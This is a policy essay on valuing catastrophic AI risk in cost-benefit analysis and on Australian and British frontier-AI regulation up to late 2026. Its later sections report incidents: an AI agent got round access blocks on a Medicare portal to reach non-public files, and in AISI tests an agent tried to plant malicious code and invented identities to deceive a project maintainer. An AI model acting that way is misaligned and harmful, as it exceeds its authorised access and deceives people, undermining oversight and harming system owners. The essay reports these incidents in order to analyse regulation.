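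Discounting similarly reduces the weight given to future generations. At 7 per cent a year, A$1 million of harm a century from now counts as about A$1,150 today. If the danger from AI is close, discounting matters much less for AI than for climate change, because ten years at 7 per cent only halves the value of a harm.

Finally, officials may count only what they can quantify. Appraisal guidance usually forbids this, but governments also set targets based on costs alone. In January 2025 President Trump ordered American agencies to identify ten rules for repeal for every new one, and to bring the total cost of new rules well below zero. Britain's government plans to cut the administrative costs of regulation by a quarter. Under either target, officials would count the costs of a rule that prevented a catastrophe but not its benefits.

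### An illustrative calculation

Break-even analysis does not require analysts to choose a probability. They calculate how much a policy would have to reduce a risk for its benefits to equal its costs, and ministers then judge whether the policy could plausibly achieve that reduction.

Suppose, for illustration, that a safeguard such as compulsory testing of frontier models cost Australia A$5.8 billion, or 5 per cent of the A$116 billion that the Productivity Commission expects AI to add to the economy over a decade. Australia has about 27 million people, so a catastrophe that killed 1 per cent of them would kill 270,000. At A$5.87 million each, those lives are worth A$1.58 trillion. The safeguard would therefore break even if it reduced the probability of such a catastrophe over that decade by about 0.37 percentage points.

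| Share of Australians killed | Deaths | Value of the lives | Break-even reduction in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 27,000 | A$158 billion | 3.7 percentage points (1 in 27) |
| 1% | 270,000 | A$1.58 trillion | 0.37 percentage points (1 in 273) |
| Everyone | 27 million | A$158 trillion | 0.0037 percentage points (1 in 27,300) |

If a catastrophe that killed 1 per cent of Australians had a 1 per cent chance of happening, the safeguard would have to reduce that chance to about 0.63 per cent. Using the previous official value of a statistical life, A$5.7 million, the required reduction is nearly the same, at 1 in 265, or about 0.38 percentage points.

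Some of the example's omissions make the safeguard look better than it is. The A$116 billion is a yearly gain that builds up over ten years, so a safeguard that took 5 per cent of the gain each year would cost about A$30 billion over the decade. To justify that cost, it would have to reduce the probability of the catastrophe that kills 1 per cent of the population by at least 1 in 53. If the cost came at the start and the catastrophe at the end, discounting at 7 per cent would nearly double the reduction needed.

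The safeguard might also lead to deaths. Roughly 187,000 Australians die each year. If AI could prevent 1 per cent of those deaths and the safeguard delayed this by a year, the lives lost would be worth about A$11 billion at the full official value, nearly twice the safeguard's direct cost. The true figure would be lower, because most people who die are old and the official value is based on a young adult.

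Other omissions make the safeguard look worse. The example ignores injuries, ruined cities, deaths abroad and everyone who would have been born later. It also applies the value of a statistical life well beyond its purpose. That value reflects what people pay to avoid small, separate risks, but the table uses it to value the whole population, at nearly 60 times the country's annual output. People might pay more to prevent the end of their society than to prevent the same number of deaths in scattered accidents.

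The biggest omission is whether Australia could reduce the probability of a catastrophe at all. It imports much of its AI, and an Australian testing rule might do little about a model that escaped control in California. Australian safeguards would do more against dangers that the country can block at home, for example by checking orders for synthetic DNA or protecting the electricity grid.

### Official rules

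The main official guidance does not prevent a calculation like this. *The Green Book* (2026), the British Treasury's current appraisal manual, lists security among the components of social value and tells officials to consider effects that they cannot express in money. They must also do break-even analysis by calculating "switching values", the points at which a change in one assumption would make a proposal bad value. The instructions cover regulation as well as spending.

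British policy appraisal has for years accounted for catastrophe through the discount rate. In the Green Book's 2022 edition, the standard rate of 3.5 per cent included 1 percentage point for the chance that a disaster would wipe out a policy's benefits. This makes sense for a railway, which would be of little use if society collapsed, but less sense for a policy meant to prevent the collapse, because it treats the danger as fixed and gives future benefits less weight as a result. After several organisations raised concerns about discounting, the Treasury commissioned an independent review, the *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026*, and published its conclusions on 30 June.

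American guidance on cost-benefit analysis has changed twice in two years. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's instructions to agencies, told them to discount future effects at both 3 and 7 per cent and to focus on effects on people in the United States. The Biden administration's revision of November 2023 lowered the main rate to 2 per cent and let agencies count effects abroad in more cases, such as when American action might encourage other countries to follow. A harm of $1 million a century from now counts as $52,000 at 3 per cent and $138,000 at 2 per cent. In January 2025 Trump ordered the budget office to withdraw the revision and restore the 2003 text.

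The older circular still lets agencies account for catastrophes. It recommends break-even analysis, which it calls threshold analysis, when important benefits are hard to measure, and it requires agencies to analyze uncertainty formally for rules with effects above $1 billion a year. The Department of Homeland Security, a security agency, has already used this economists' method for counter-terrorism rules, including a 2016 rule on airport body scanners, because it could not estimate how often terrorists would attack. Economic agencies find this kind of risk the hardest to price.

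Australia's Office of Impact Analysis asks for sensitivity tests on the number of deaths prevented and the costs to business, and discourages arbitrary changes to the value of life or the discount rate. This approach would suit an AI safeguard well, because the safeguard's effect on the number of deaths is by far the least certain part of the calculation.

When the European Commission assessed its AI Act in 2021, it put figures mainly on the costs. It estimated that bringing a typical high-risk system worth €170,000 into line with the law would cost €6,000 to €7,000, and that verifying compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. It described the benefits, chiefly safety and fundamental rights, but did not estimate their total value in euros. The 2021 figures also do not cover the duties that legislators later added for the most capable general-purpose models, such as assessing systemic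 risks. The part of the Act most relevant to catastrophe therefore became law without a published estimate of its costs or benefits.

### Risk registers

Governments assess some catastrophes outside cost-benefit analysis. Britain's National Risk Register plots dangers on a grid by likelihood and impact. For each danger, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version they find plausible after setting aside highly unlikely variants. The 2023 edition's pandemic scenario had up to 840,000 deaths and a 5 to 25 per cent chance of happening within five years.

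A grid helps ministers compare floods with power cuts, but it is too coarse for extreme risks. The lowest likelihood band in the 2023 edition covered everything below 0.2 per cent, so it grouped a 1-in-600 danger with a 1-in-a-million one. The highest band for deaths started at roughly 1,000, so a catastrophe that killed everyone would fall in the same band as one that killed 2,000 people, even though preventing the first would be worth tens of thousands of times more. A House of Lords committee complained in 2021 that the government paid too little attention to unlikely but extreme risks.

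The 2023 edition classed AI as a "chronic" risk, one that builds up over time, and did not plot it on the grid. In 2025 the government published a separate analysis of 26 chronic risks, including AI, and again did not plot AI. The chronic category may be right for lost jobs or disinformation, but a cyber attack by an uncontrolled model would be a sudden event like the others on the register.

Other countries differ more in format than in their treatment of AI. The Netherlands also plots likelihood against impact, but scores impact on six national interests, from physical safety to the international legal order. Australia publishes no comparable register of all hazards. In the United States, a 2022 law required an assessment of global catastrophic risks, and the research organisation RAND published one in 2024. It covered AI, asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.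 It treated AI largely as something that could make other catastrophes worse, and did not give a single probability for the danger.

No government appears to have published a monetary estimate of the cost of an AI catastrophe. The nearest official figure is probably the Bank of England's estimate of the damage from a crash in AI shares, a scenario about investors' disappointment. Outside government, the insurance market Lloyd's of London estimated in 2023 that a major cyber attack on payments could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, though the estimate was not specifically about AI.

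### Fat tails

Economists have argued for years about whether cost-benefit analysis works for catastrophes. Much of the argument goes back to Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Weitzman guessed that doubling greenhouse gases had a 5 per cent chance of eventually warming the planet by more than 10°C, and a 1 per cent chance of warming it by more than 20°C. He called these estimates "wildly uncertain" and argued that the uncertainty itself should worry people.

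A distribution has a fat tail if the probability of extreme outcomes falls only slowly as they get more extreme. Human height has a thin tail, since people 2.5 metres tall are very rare and nobody is 5 metres tall. Deaths in wars have a much fatter tail, because a few wars have killed many times more people than a typical war.

Weitzman calculated how much people today should give up to secure one extra unit of consumption in the future:

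E[M] = β ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

Here y is the logarithm of future consumption relative to today's, and f(y) is the probability of each value. β gives less weight to the future, and η measures aversion to risk. As y falls towards ruin, e^(−ηy) grows exponentially. This reflects the fact that an extra loaf of bread is worth far more to a starving person than to a rich one.

If f(y) is a bell curve of known width, the probability of ruin falls faster than the value of the loaf rises, so the total is finite. But people have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, which gives the distribution a fatter tail. The value of the loaf then rises faster than the probability falls, and the total is infinite.

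Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem". To get a usable number, he set a minimum level of consumption, based on something like the value of a statistical life for a whole civilisation. The result depends heavily on that value and grows without limit as the value rises. Even with an ordinary value of life of about 100 times annual consumption, an analyst would have to consider losses of up to 99 per cent of consumption. On this view, vague probabilities are a reason to take a catastrophe more seriously, because the vagueness raises the probability assigned to extreme losses.

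William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied that the theorem's conditions are "limited" (Nordhaus, *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, 2009). He set out a simpler version in a later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010). Suppose that the probability of consumption falling to a very low level c is proportional to c^k, so that a small k means a fat tail, and let α measure aversion to risk. The expected value of an extra unit of consumption is then finite as long as

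α < 1 + k

Nordhaus estimated k from falls in output across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Most of his estimates were around 4, but those for the worst collapses were closer to 2.4. If k is 3, the theorem holds only if α is at least 4, and economists commonly use about 2.

Nordhaus also thought that the theorem had absurd implications. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance that it will hit. People do not behave like this, and it is hard to see why they should. He added that an enormous expected loss does not by itself justify a policy, because the policy may do nothing about the worst outcomes.

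In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009), which answered the first of these papers, Weitzman said he cared more about the basic ideas than the particular mathematics. He pointed out that Nordhaus's own advice on climate policy changed a great deal depending on the formula chosen for damage at high temperatures, and that nobody had observed such damage.

Nordhaus seems right about the infinities, since a finite value of life removes them and gives the last row of the Australian table a finite answer. But his historical evidence is a poor guide to AI. The countries in his data went through wars and collapses while the rest of the world could still trade with them and send aid, so we cannot infer from their experience how likely a worldwide catastrophe from a new technology would be. Nordhaus himself listed "robotic enslavement" with asteroids among the exotic possibilities that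 deserve attention.

### The value of waiting

A policy can pass a cost-benefit test and still be a mistake if waiting would have been better. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974 for the development of natural land. A government that preserves a valley can still build on it next year, but it cannot restore the valley after building. Keeping the choice open therefore has its own value, which economists call option value.

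Suppose a new AI system would bring A$100 billion in benefits if it is safe, but has a 10 per cent chance of causing A$500 billion of permanent damage. Releasing it now has an expected value of A$40 billion, so it passes the usual test. If a year of testing would reveal whether the system is safe, and would cost A$10 billion in lost benefits, waiting has an expected value of A$81 billion. If instead the damage could be repaired for A$20 billion, immediate release would have an expected value of A$88 billion and would be better than waiting.

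Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reached a similar conclusion about transformative technologies in general. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) summarises their work as showing that slower adoption can be best when the harms are partly irreversible. This is the main qualification to the Productivity Commission's preference for adopting first and legislating later. However, waiting has option value only if people learn something in the meantime. A pause without testing only delays the same risk, and if only one country pauses, it may not delay the risk by much.

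### Growth against extinction

In the same paper, Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, society uses a powerful AI for T years. Consumption per person grows at a rate g, to c₀e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly risk of extinction. It is worth continuing for another year as long as

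δ × v(c) ≤ g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States this is about 6, because people value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000.

If AI adds 10 per cent a year to consumption and carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe, it is worth starting, because the gain of 10 per cent exceeds the expected loss of 6 per cent. As people get richer, they value their lives more highly relative to further consumption. They should stop once this relative value, v(c), rises from 6 to 10, because the expected loss then equals the gain. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the expected loss begins at 12 per cent, so they should never start.

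When society should stop running the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones represents with γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last. With a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent and γ of 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, growing 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57 per cent richer and has accepted a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

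Jones's second model assumes that AI poses a risk of extinction only once, when it is adopted. Growth without AI is 2 per cent, and AI may also help people live longer. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
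| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ of 2 or more, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small catastrophic risk, because wealth can add only a limited amount to the value of a life. Longer lives justify a far larger risk because they are the same kind of benefit as survival. Giving future generations more weight strengthens this effect, as long as they would live longer too.

These results offer little support for deploying AI quickly. The 29 per cent figure depends on the assumptions that AI doubles life expectancy to 200 years and that society must choose between adopting AI now and never having it. Jones notes that safety research or delay might reduce the risk before adoption. A later essay, also called *The AI Dilemma*, extends the model and finds that the case for accepting high risks is weaker when the model allows for growth without advanced AI. Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance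 that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of people, although many people would consider extinction much worse.

### How much to spend on safety

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumed that AI development would go ahead and asked how much to spend on making it safer. The best share of GDP, s, satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = e × δ × V

where e is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1 per cent, δ is the risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Jones's cautious figures are 0.01, 1 per cent and 180, which give 1.8 per cent of GDP.

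For the full model, he assumed a 1 per cent risk of extinction over ten years and a value of life of $10 million. He also assumed that spending could eliminate at most half the risk, and that spending a year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The best policy was to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade, reducing the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. In 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. For Australia, that average would be about A$216 billion a year, more than the total gain the Productivity Commission expects from AI.

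Jones compared this with Covid-19, when Americans faced a risk of death of around 0.3 per cent and gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response. He conceded that nobody has shown that 4 per cent was the right amount.

In a third of his simulations, the best policy was to spend nothing. This happens when the risk is very small or when money does little to reduce it. In his baseline case, spending nothing would be best if the initial risk were 0.1 per cent, or if money could eliminate only a tenth of the risk. The assumptions about effectiveness are essentially guesses, since nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of spending would reduce the risk.

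Other countries' decisions matter more for small countries. Jones based his figures on the American economy, which is about 17 times the size of Australia's. If the same share of GDP bought Australia a seventeenth as much safety, its optimal spending when acting alone would be zero under Jones's baseline assumptions. The result would be very different if Australia were contributing to an international effort. A finance ministry could thus accept Jones's argument and still decline to act until other countries did.

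Jones's main result does not depend on caring about people who are not yet born. Shulman and Thornley make a similar argument about catastrophes in general in *Longtermism's Limited Role*. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent disasters such as nuclear wars, pandemics and AI catastrophes. Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, also argue for much more prevention, but Shulman and Thornley object that longtermist reasoning would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which democratic governments cannot demand.

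### Invented probabilities and missing ones

Critics of such calculations object that tiny, invented probabilities can justify almost anything. In the Australian example, a campaigner only has to claim that a safeguard cuts the chance of extinction by 1 in 27,000, and nobody could prove the claim wrong. Twenty such safeguards against twenty imagined dangers would use up the whole A$116 billion. An opponent could reply that the safeguard raises the chance of extinction by the same amount, perhaps by letting a more reckless country take the lead. Without evidence for either claim, the calculation does not show whether the safeguard helps.

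But leaving a risk out of a calculation has the same effect as setting its probability to zero, and hardly any expert thinks it is zero. Economic agencies also do not leave out benefits for being uncertain. The Productivity Commission acknowledged "considerable uncertainty" about AI's effect on productivity, and the estimates it collected differed by a factor of 26, but it still published a figure. It could have published a range for the harms with the same caveat.

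The objection that the numbers are invented is strong against a claim of 1 in 27,000 made without explaining how the safeguard works, but weaker against the estimated probability of catastrophe. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 comes to about 0.05 per cent a decade if spread evenly, and the Australian safeguard would break even if it removed roughly 8 per cent of the risk in a decade. That is a lot to expect of one medium-sized country's testing rule, but an agreement that covered every frontier developer could more plausibly achieve it.

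People who disagree about how likely a disaster is could therefore still agree on whether a safeguard is worth having, if they knew how well it worked. Some relevant evidence exists, such as AISI's measurements of how long its experts needed to defeat models' safeguards. But nobody has yet used results like these to estimate how many attacks the safeguards would prevent.

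## Which framing prevailed in Australia and Britain

Ministers in Canberra and London had to decide, without any published calculation to rely on, whether to impose binding rules on the companies that build frontier models. In 2024 Australia's government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, and Britain's Labour Party won an election after promising binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. Both governments had set those plans aside by May 2026, but by November they were considering new controls on frontier developers.

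Laws, budgets, institutions and leadership are better evidence of which frame prevailed than speeches, since a prime minister can promise both growth and safety without choosing between them. A law, or a decision to drop one, shows what ministers were willing to impose on companies. A budget shows what they were willing to fund, though a small sum for testing does not prove a lack of concern, because testing a model costs far less than building a data centre. The department that houses an AI body affects whom its staff meet and which targets they work towards, and the minister in charge can decide which warnings reach the cabinet.

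Decisions show most clearly which framing prevailed when economic ministries and security agencies would disagree about them. A treasury can support voluntary testing because it may reassure customers, and an intelligence service can support it because it may uncover dangers. They are more likely to disagree about a legal duty to test before release, because testing takes time and could keep a product off the market. Even then, a government may do what its treasury wanted for another reason, so a match between advice and decision is weaker evidence of influence than a minister's explanation or a document from the time.

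### Australia's guardrails

Ed Husic, then Australia's minister for industry and science, began work on AI rules in mid-2023 and proposed ten guardrails in September 2024. Henry Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, describes them as basic duties of fairness, accountability and transparency for companies that supply or use AI in high-impact settings. Except for the section on general-purpose models, the proposal was closer to consumer protection than to the main concerns of treasuries or intelligence agencies.

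In January 2025 Husic said the government was in "the final stages" of the work. But while he was still minister, Riley reported in *Husic's AI regulatory plans upended by freewheeling Trump* that the government had paused it because the new American administration was heading in the opposite direction. After the election in May 2025 Husic lost his post in a deal between Labor factions, and Tim Ayres replaced him. In August the Productivity Commission published its advice to pause the guardrails, which the government had apparently already done.

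The Commission's report still affected the argument inside the government. Startup Daily (2025) wrote on 20 August that Labor MPs had reportedly split over AI law, that tensions had grown since the report, and that the government was moving to drop the idea of a dedicated AI act.

That week the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, held a roundtable on productivity and repeated a promise to review whether AI needed new laws or existing ones were enough. SBS's *Australia may have made an AI policy 'breakthrough'* describes AI regulation as a major point of disagreement between employers and unions at the meeting. Unions wanted employers to be required to consult staff before introducing AI tools, while business groups warned that more regulation would slow adoption. Unions and the technology industry did agree to work on a way to pay artists and writers whose work companies use to train AI. Loss of control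 was unlikely to come up at a meeting about productivity that was mainly between employers and unions.

Alex Antic of UNSW Canberra had tried to bring frontier models into the debate a week earlier. In The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* (2025), he argued that gap analyses "should inform and refine guardrails, not postpone them". He pointed out that neither consumer law nor the rules for medical devices account for AI systems that deceive people or make plans of their own. These examples were well chosen, because the Commission was citing the results of officials' reviews of those two areas of law to support its method.

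### The National AI Plan

The Australian government's National AI Plan, published on 2 December 2025, includes no mandatory guardrails. The plan has three goals, which are to capture the opportunity, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. Its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, makes established laws "the foundation" for dealing with AI's risks. Regulators are to look for harms in their own fields and report any gaps in the law to a new AI Safety Institute. This is very close to the Commission's advice, although the government also promised to intervene if it found more regulation necessary.

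Fraser complains that ministers abandoned the guardrails "with almost no explanation", after a long consultation had found existing law inadequate. Region (2026) reported that they also scrapped a promised advisory body of AI experts after spending almost A$200,000 searching for members.

Australia's AI Safety Institute received A$29.8 million over four years and will get A$7.9 million a year after that, according to the government's response to a Senate inquiry (Australian Government, 2026). Its job is to test frontier models and advise ministers and regulators, and the government said it "will not be a regulator". The response also listed A$47 million for training graduates in AI and other new technologies, A$362 million in research grants, and A$1 billion for investment in critical technologies including AI. These sums cover different periods and purposes, and a small institute can use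 other countries' test results, but the government was spending much more on developing AI and related technologies than on looking for their dangers.

Security agencies had a part in the plan, mostly through work already under way. The Department of Home Affairs leads on national security policy for AI and was coordinating a multi-agency group on synthetic biology. The plan mentions artificial general intelligence as an emerging threat for security agencies to address with foreign partners, whereas American government economists left it out of their analysis. In the response to the Senate, Home Affairs judged that AI would "almost certainly amplify and reshape existing national security risks".

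In a more practical advisory, Home Affairs warned other departments to expect a "vulnerability storm" as frontier models cut the time an attack takes from days to hours. It recommended basic security and, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, told departments they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected. These public statements placed more demands on Australian officials than on AI developers, so they posed little challenge to the plan's reliance on existing law.

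### Australia after the Medicare breach

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese took charge of AI policy himself in July 2026. In *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney, he announced an Office of AI in his own department and a set of mandatory "Australian Standards". The treasurer would remain responsible for AI's role in productivity, while the deputy prime minister, who is also the defence minister, and the home affairs minister would handle national security. A media release with the same title, by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, gave early 2027 as the expected date for legislation.

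The July standards mainly concerned data centres and copyright. Large data centres would have to put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out, and companies could not train AI on Australian books, music or journalism unless the creators had control. Albanese did not want to legislate for every possible risk because he thought doing so might leave Australia "missing out on investment altogether".

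He also called AI a critical and urgent priority for the armed forces and security agencies. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports both this and a promise to respond to misuse by extremists. The speech drew at least as much on the defence ministries' case for adopting AI quickly as on the intelligence agencies' fears about it. Three ministers, Ayres, Leigh and Charlton, signed the government's announcement of its AI safety priorities that month, and one of them was from the Treasury portfolio.

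Albanese apparently did not yet know that an AI agent had broken into a government website. On 18 June, an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got round the blocks on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached non-public files. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that it obtained no personal details. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the government only in September, in a message to a general inbox that staff check once a day.

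On 10 November Albanese announced a safety regulator and six duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) reports that companies would have to keep security controls in place throughout development and use, manage serious risks, report incidents, allow independent assessment, publish their safety frameworks and keep up with changes to the standards. On the same day the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that these include considering criminal penalties for the worst violations of the rules.

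The new duties reflect a security agency's concerns much more than the 2024 guardrails did. They would bind developers of frontier models but not, for example, an employer who uses AI to choose between job applicants. The government has therefore kept most of the Commission's approach to ordinary uses of AI, but for frontier developers it has chosen the kind of AI-specific law that the Commission ranked last.

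The Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. The Commission told reviewers to look for gaps like this, but the government learned of this one from an actual breach, three months late, rather than from a review. A defender of the Commission could still argue that its method worked, because the government decided to legislate once it knew about the problem. The delay did little harm because the files held only aggregated data. Waiting for an incident to reveal a gap in a country's defences against engineered pathogens would do much more harm.

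Ministers also continued to make the growth argument in their case for the new law, presenting its duties as a way to build trust and attract investment. Anna-Maria Arabia, the chief executive of a new Australian Council on AI Strategy, said the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain, and wanted to "attract training compute to Australia". When the government announced the duties, it did not give a date for the bill, the size of the penalties or an estimate of the cost to companies, so the security agencies had gained only a promise of legislation.

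### Britain's promised AI bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" for the few companies that build the most capable AI systems. The pledge was narrower than Husic's plan and closer from the start to intelligence agencies' concerns. But in its first King's Speech, which sets out the laws a government plans to pass, the new government promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" (Joe Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*).

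In February 2025 ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and their press release presented the change as part of an effort to "unleash growth". Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told Parliament how the two were connected, treating growth as the aim and security as a condition for it. He began with a plan for "prosperity and wealth creation" and argued that none of it would be possible unless Britain could mitigate AI's risks (Kyle 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

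The practical changes mostly favoured security. Kyle said the institute would work with the defence ministry's laboratory, the NCSC and the wider national security community, and would set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. It would not work on free speech or decide what counts as bias. Kyle dropped the word "safety" but kept loss of control as a concern, warning that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. But the institute still relied on developers agreeing to give it access, and the new name gave it no power to require this.

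That same month the Guardian, citing Labour sources, reported that ministers had delayed the AI bill as they sought to align with the Trump administration. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 included bills on cyber security, health data, police reform, digital identity and facial recognition, but none on AI.

It did include a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would create "sandboxes" where companies could test AI tools with fewer safeguards under controlled conditions. *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that industry groups welcomed this but thought businesses still lacked clarity. Others worried about the loss of safeguards and parliamentary scrutiny. Sandboxes can help a regulator learn how a product behaves, but ministers had promised new duties for the most powerful models and were now offering exemptions for companies trying out AI. As of May 2026,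 the economic frame had clearly prevailed in Britain's legislative plans.

### Voluntary or compulsory testing

AISI, the renamed institute, soon produced some of the best evidence for stronger rules. Over four days in late July 2026 it ran 122 cyber security tests on AI agents and recorded 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the tests. In the most serious case, an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented online identities to try to persuade a maintainer to approve the code, but failed. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards to measure the most they could do. The results therefore do not show how often agents would take unauthorised actions in ordinary use.

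Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament on 8 July that the government's approach might eventually include legislation. He also said that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI already let AISI test their main new models before release. In August the government was still defending the voluntary system without ruling out a law. An early draft of such a law would have had to settle whether to test only the underlying model or the agent that a customer gets once the model has tools, passwords and internet access. AISI's July results suggest that testing the model alone would miss a lot.

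In September ministers resisted two attempts to go further. They refused to extend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services, to AI developers. They also declined to support the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, the MP Alex Sobel's proposal to ban the development of superintelligent AI. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers said a ban was not the "right approach" but that they were "exploring" narrower action on national security risks. Ministers therefore accepted part of the security agencies' description of the problem but rejected the most drastic remedy.

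The government's position changed again in October. On 8 October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Four days later, the Cabinet Office announced that it would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against AI risks, including loss of control, and look at ways to report near misses. Soon afterwards, ministers proposed adding a clause to the bill that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) called the discretion this clause would give ministers very broad.

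Narayan gave the clearest reason for this change in his speech of 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He recalled that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when Britain created an inspectorate with four inspectors for thousands of mills, and he concluded that the state needs expert institutions as well as laws. AISI, with over a hundred technical experts, is already much better staffed than that inspectorate, but factory owners could not legally turn the inspectors away. Narayan said, "We will legislate wherever necessary," and told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control.

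The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had given Narayan a seat at the cabinet table and made AI a central theme of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Narayan's speech appeared under the names of both the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Leadership on AI had thus moved towards the centre of government, as it had in Australia, though a business department still shared it.

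Parliament's pressure for legislation combined the two frames. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including no legal right of access to models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to stop a developer. The MPs argued that AI would not spread through the economy unless people trusted it, and that recent incidents had damaged that trust. The committee, which examines a business department, was therefore recommending for economic reasons much of what a security agency might want.

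The disagreement became public in early December. In her speech on the 5th, Metreweli of MI6 called for pre-release testing to become the norm. The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring it. He told the BBC that "the challenge would be if you were to take a regulatory, a legal step" and then lost access to the best models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026). He also pointed to the concentration of frontier development in the United States and China (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

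Reynolds and Metreweli did not wholly contradict each other, since testing can become normal without becoming compulsory. A power to inspect a company, as in the October clause, is different from a duty on every company to have its models tested before release. But one would expect economic and security agencies to differ over compulsory testing, and the business secretary gave the government's answer. He had a security argument as well as an economic one. Constantin reports that officials feared AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator, which would leave Britain's threat assessments less well informed.

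### Why the two governments held back

Pressure from Washington is the best-documented explanation in both countries. In an interview with Australia's ABC News (2026), Husic said of the guardrails, "We blinked in the face of Donald Trump". He recalled that Trump and Elon Musk were already attacking Australia over its social media laws, and said the government had decided to "duck that fight". Ayres disputes this account, and Husic had reason to be bitter about losing his job. But Riley had reported the same cause while Husic was still the minister responsible.

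Reynolds openly gave loss of access as his reason in December 2026. The Guardian's report from February 2025 makes it plausible that ministers had a similar motive when they dropped the AI bill earlier, but Reynolds's statement does not prove it. Inside Story (2026) reports that Trump issued an order in June 2026 restricting global access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a more restricted version of it. America's allies could evidently lose access even without passing a law that offended Washington or the companies. Ministers could conclude either that Britain should avoid provoking anyone or that restraint offers little protection. If Australia passes its new duties, it may test whether the fear of losing access is justified. OpenAI has so far responded to the proposed duties by offering to help draft them.

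The evidence for Treasury influence is weaker than the similarity between the Productivity Commission's advice and the National AI Plan suggests, because the guardrails had stalled before the Commission published anything about them. Chalmers did repeat the Commission's case for reviewing existing law, and the plan largely followed its method. The Commission's report may well have led ministers to abandon the guardrails rather than just delay them, by giving them a respectable reason and a figure of A$116 billion to quote.

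In June 2025 Husic, who had clashed with Chalmers in cabinet, complained that "hard heads" in the Treasury had limited Australia's technology development (*Treasury hard heads holding back tech sector*). He did not complain there that they had stopped his guardrails, though the lack of a published document does not prove that the department had no say in the guardrails. In Britain, the growth aims of the 2026 bills fit what a finance ministry would want, but they do not show that the Treasury blocked an AI bill.

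Industry had access to officials. OpenAI sent a draft announcement to officials, including one at the Treasury, on 4 December 2025, according to emails that Australia's industry department released under freedom-of-information law (DISR, 2026). The government had published its plan two days earlier, so these emails cannot explain the plan's contents. They show a company coordinating publicity with officials, which is common when a government is seeking investment. Business groups had also argued publicly against new rules at Chalmers's roundtable.

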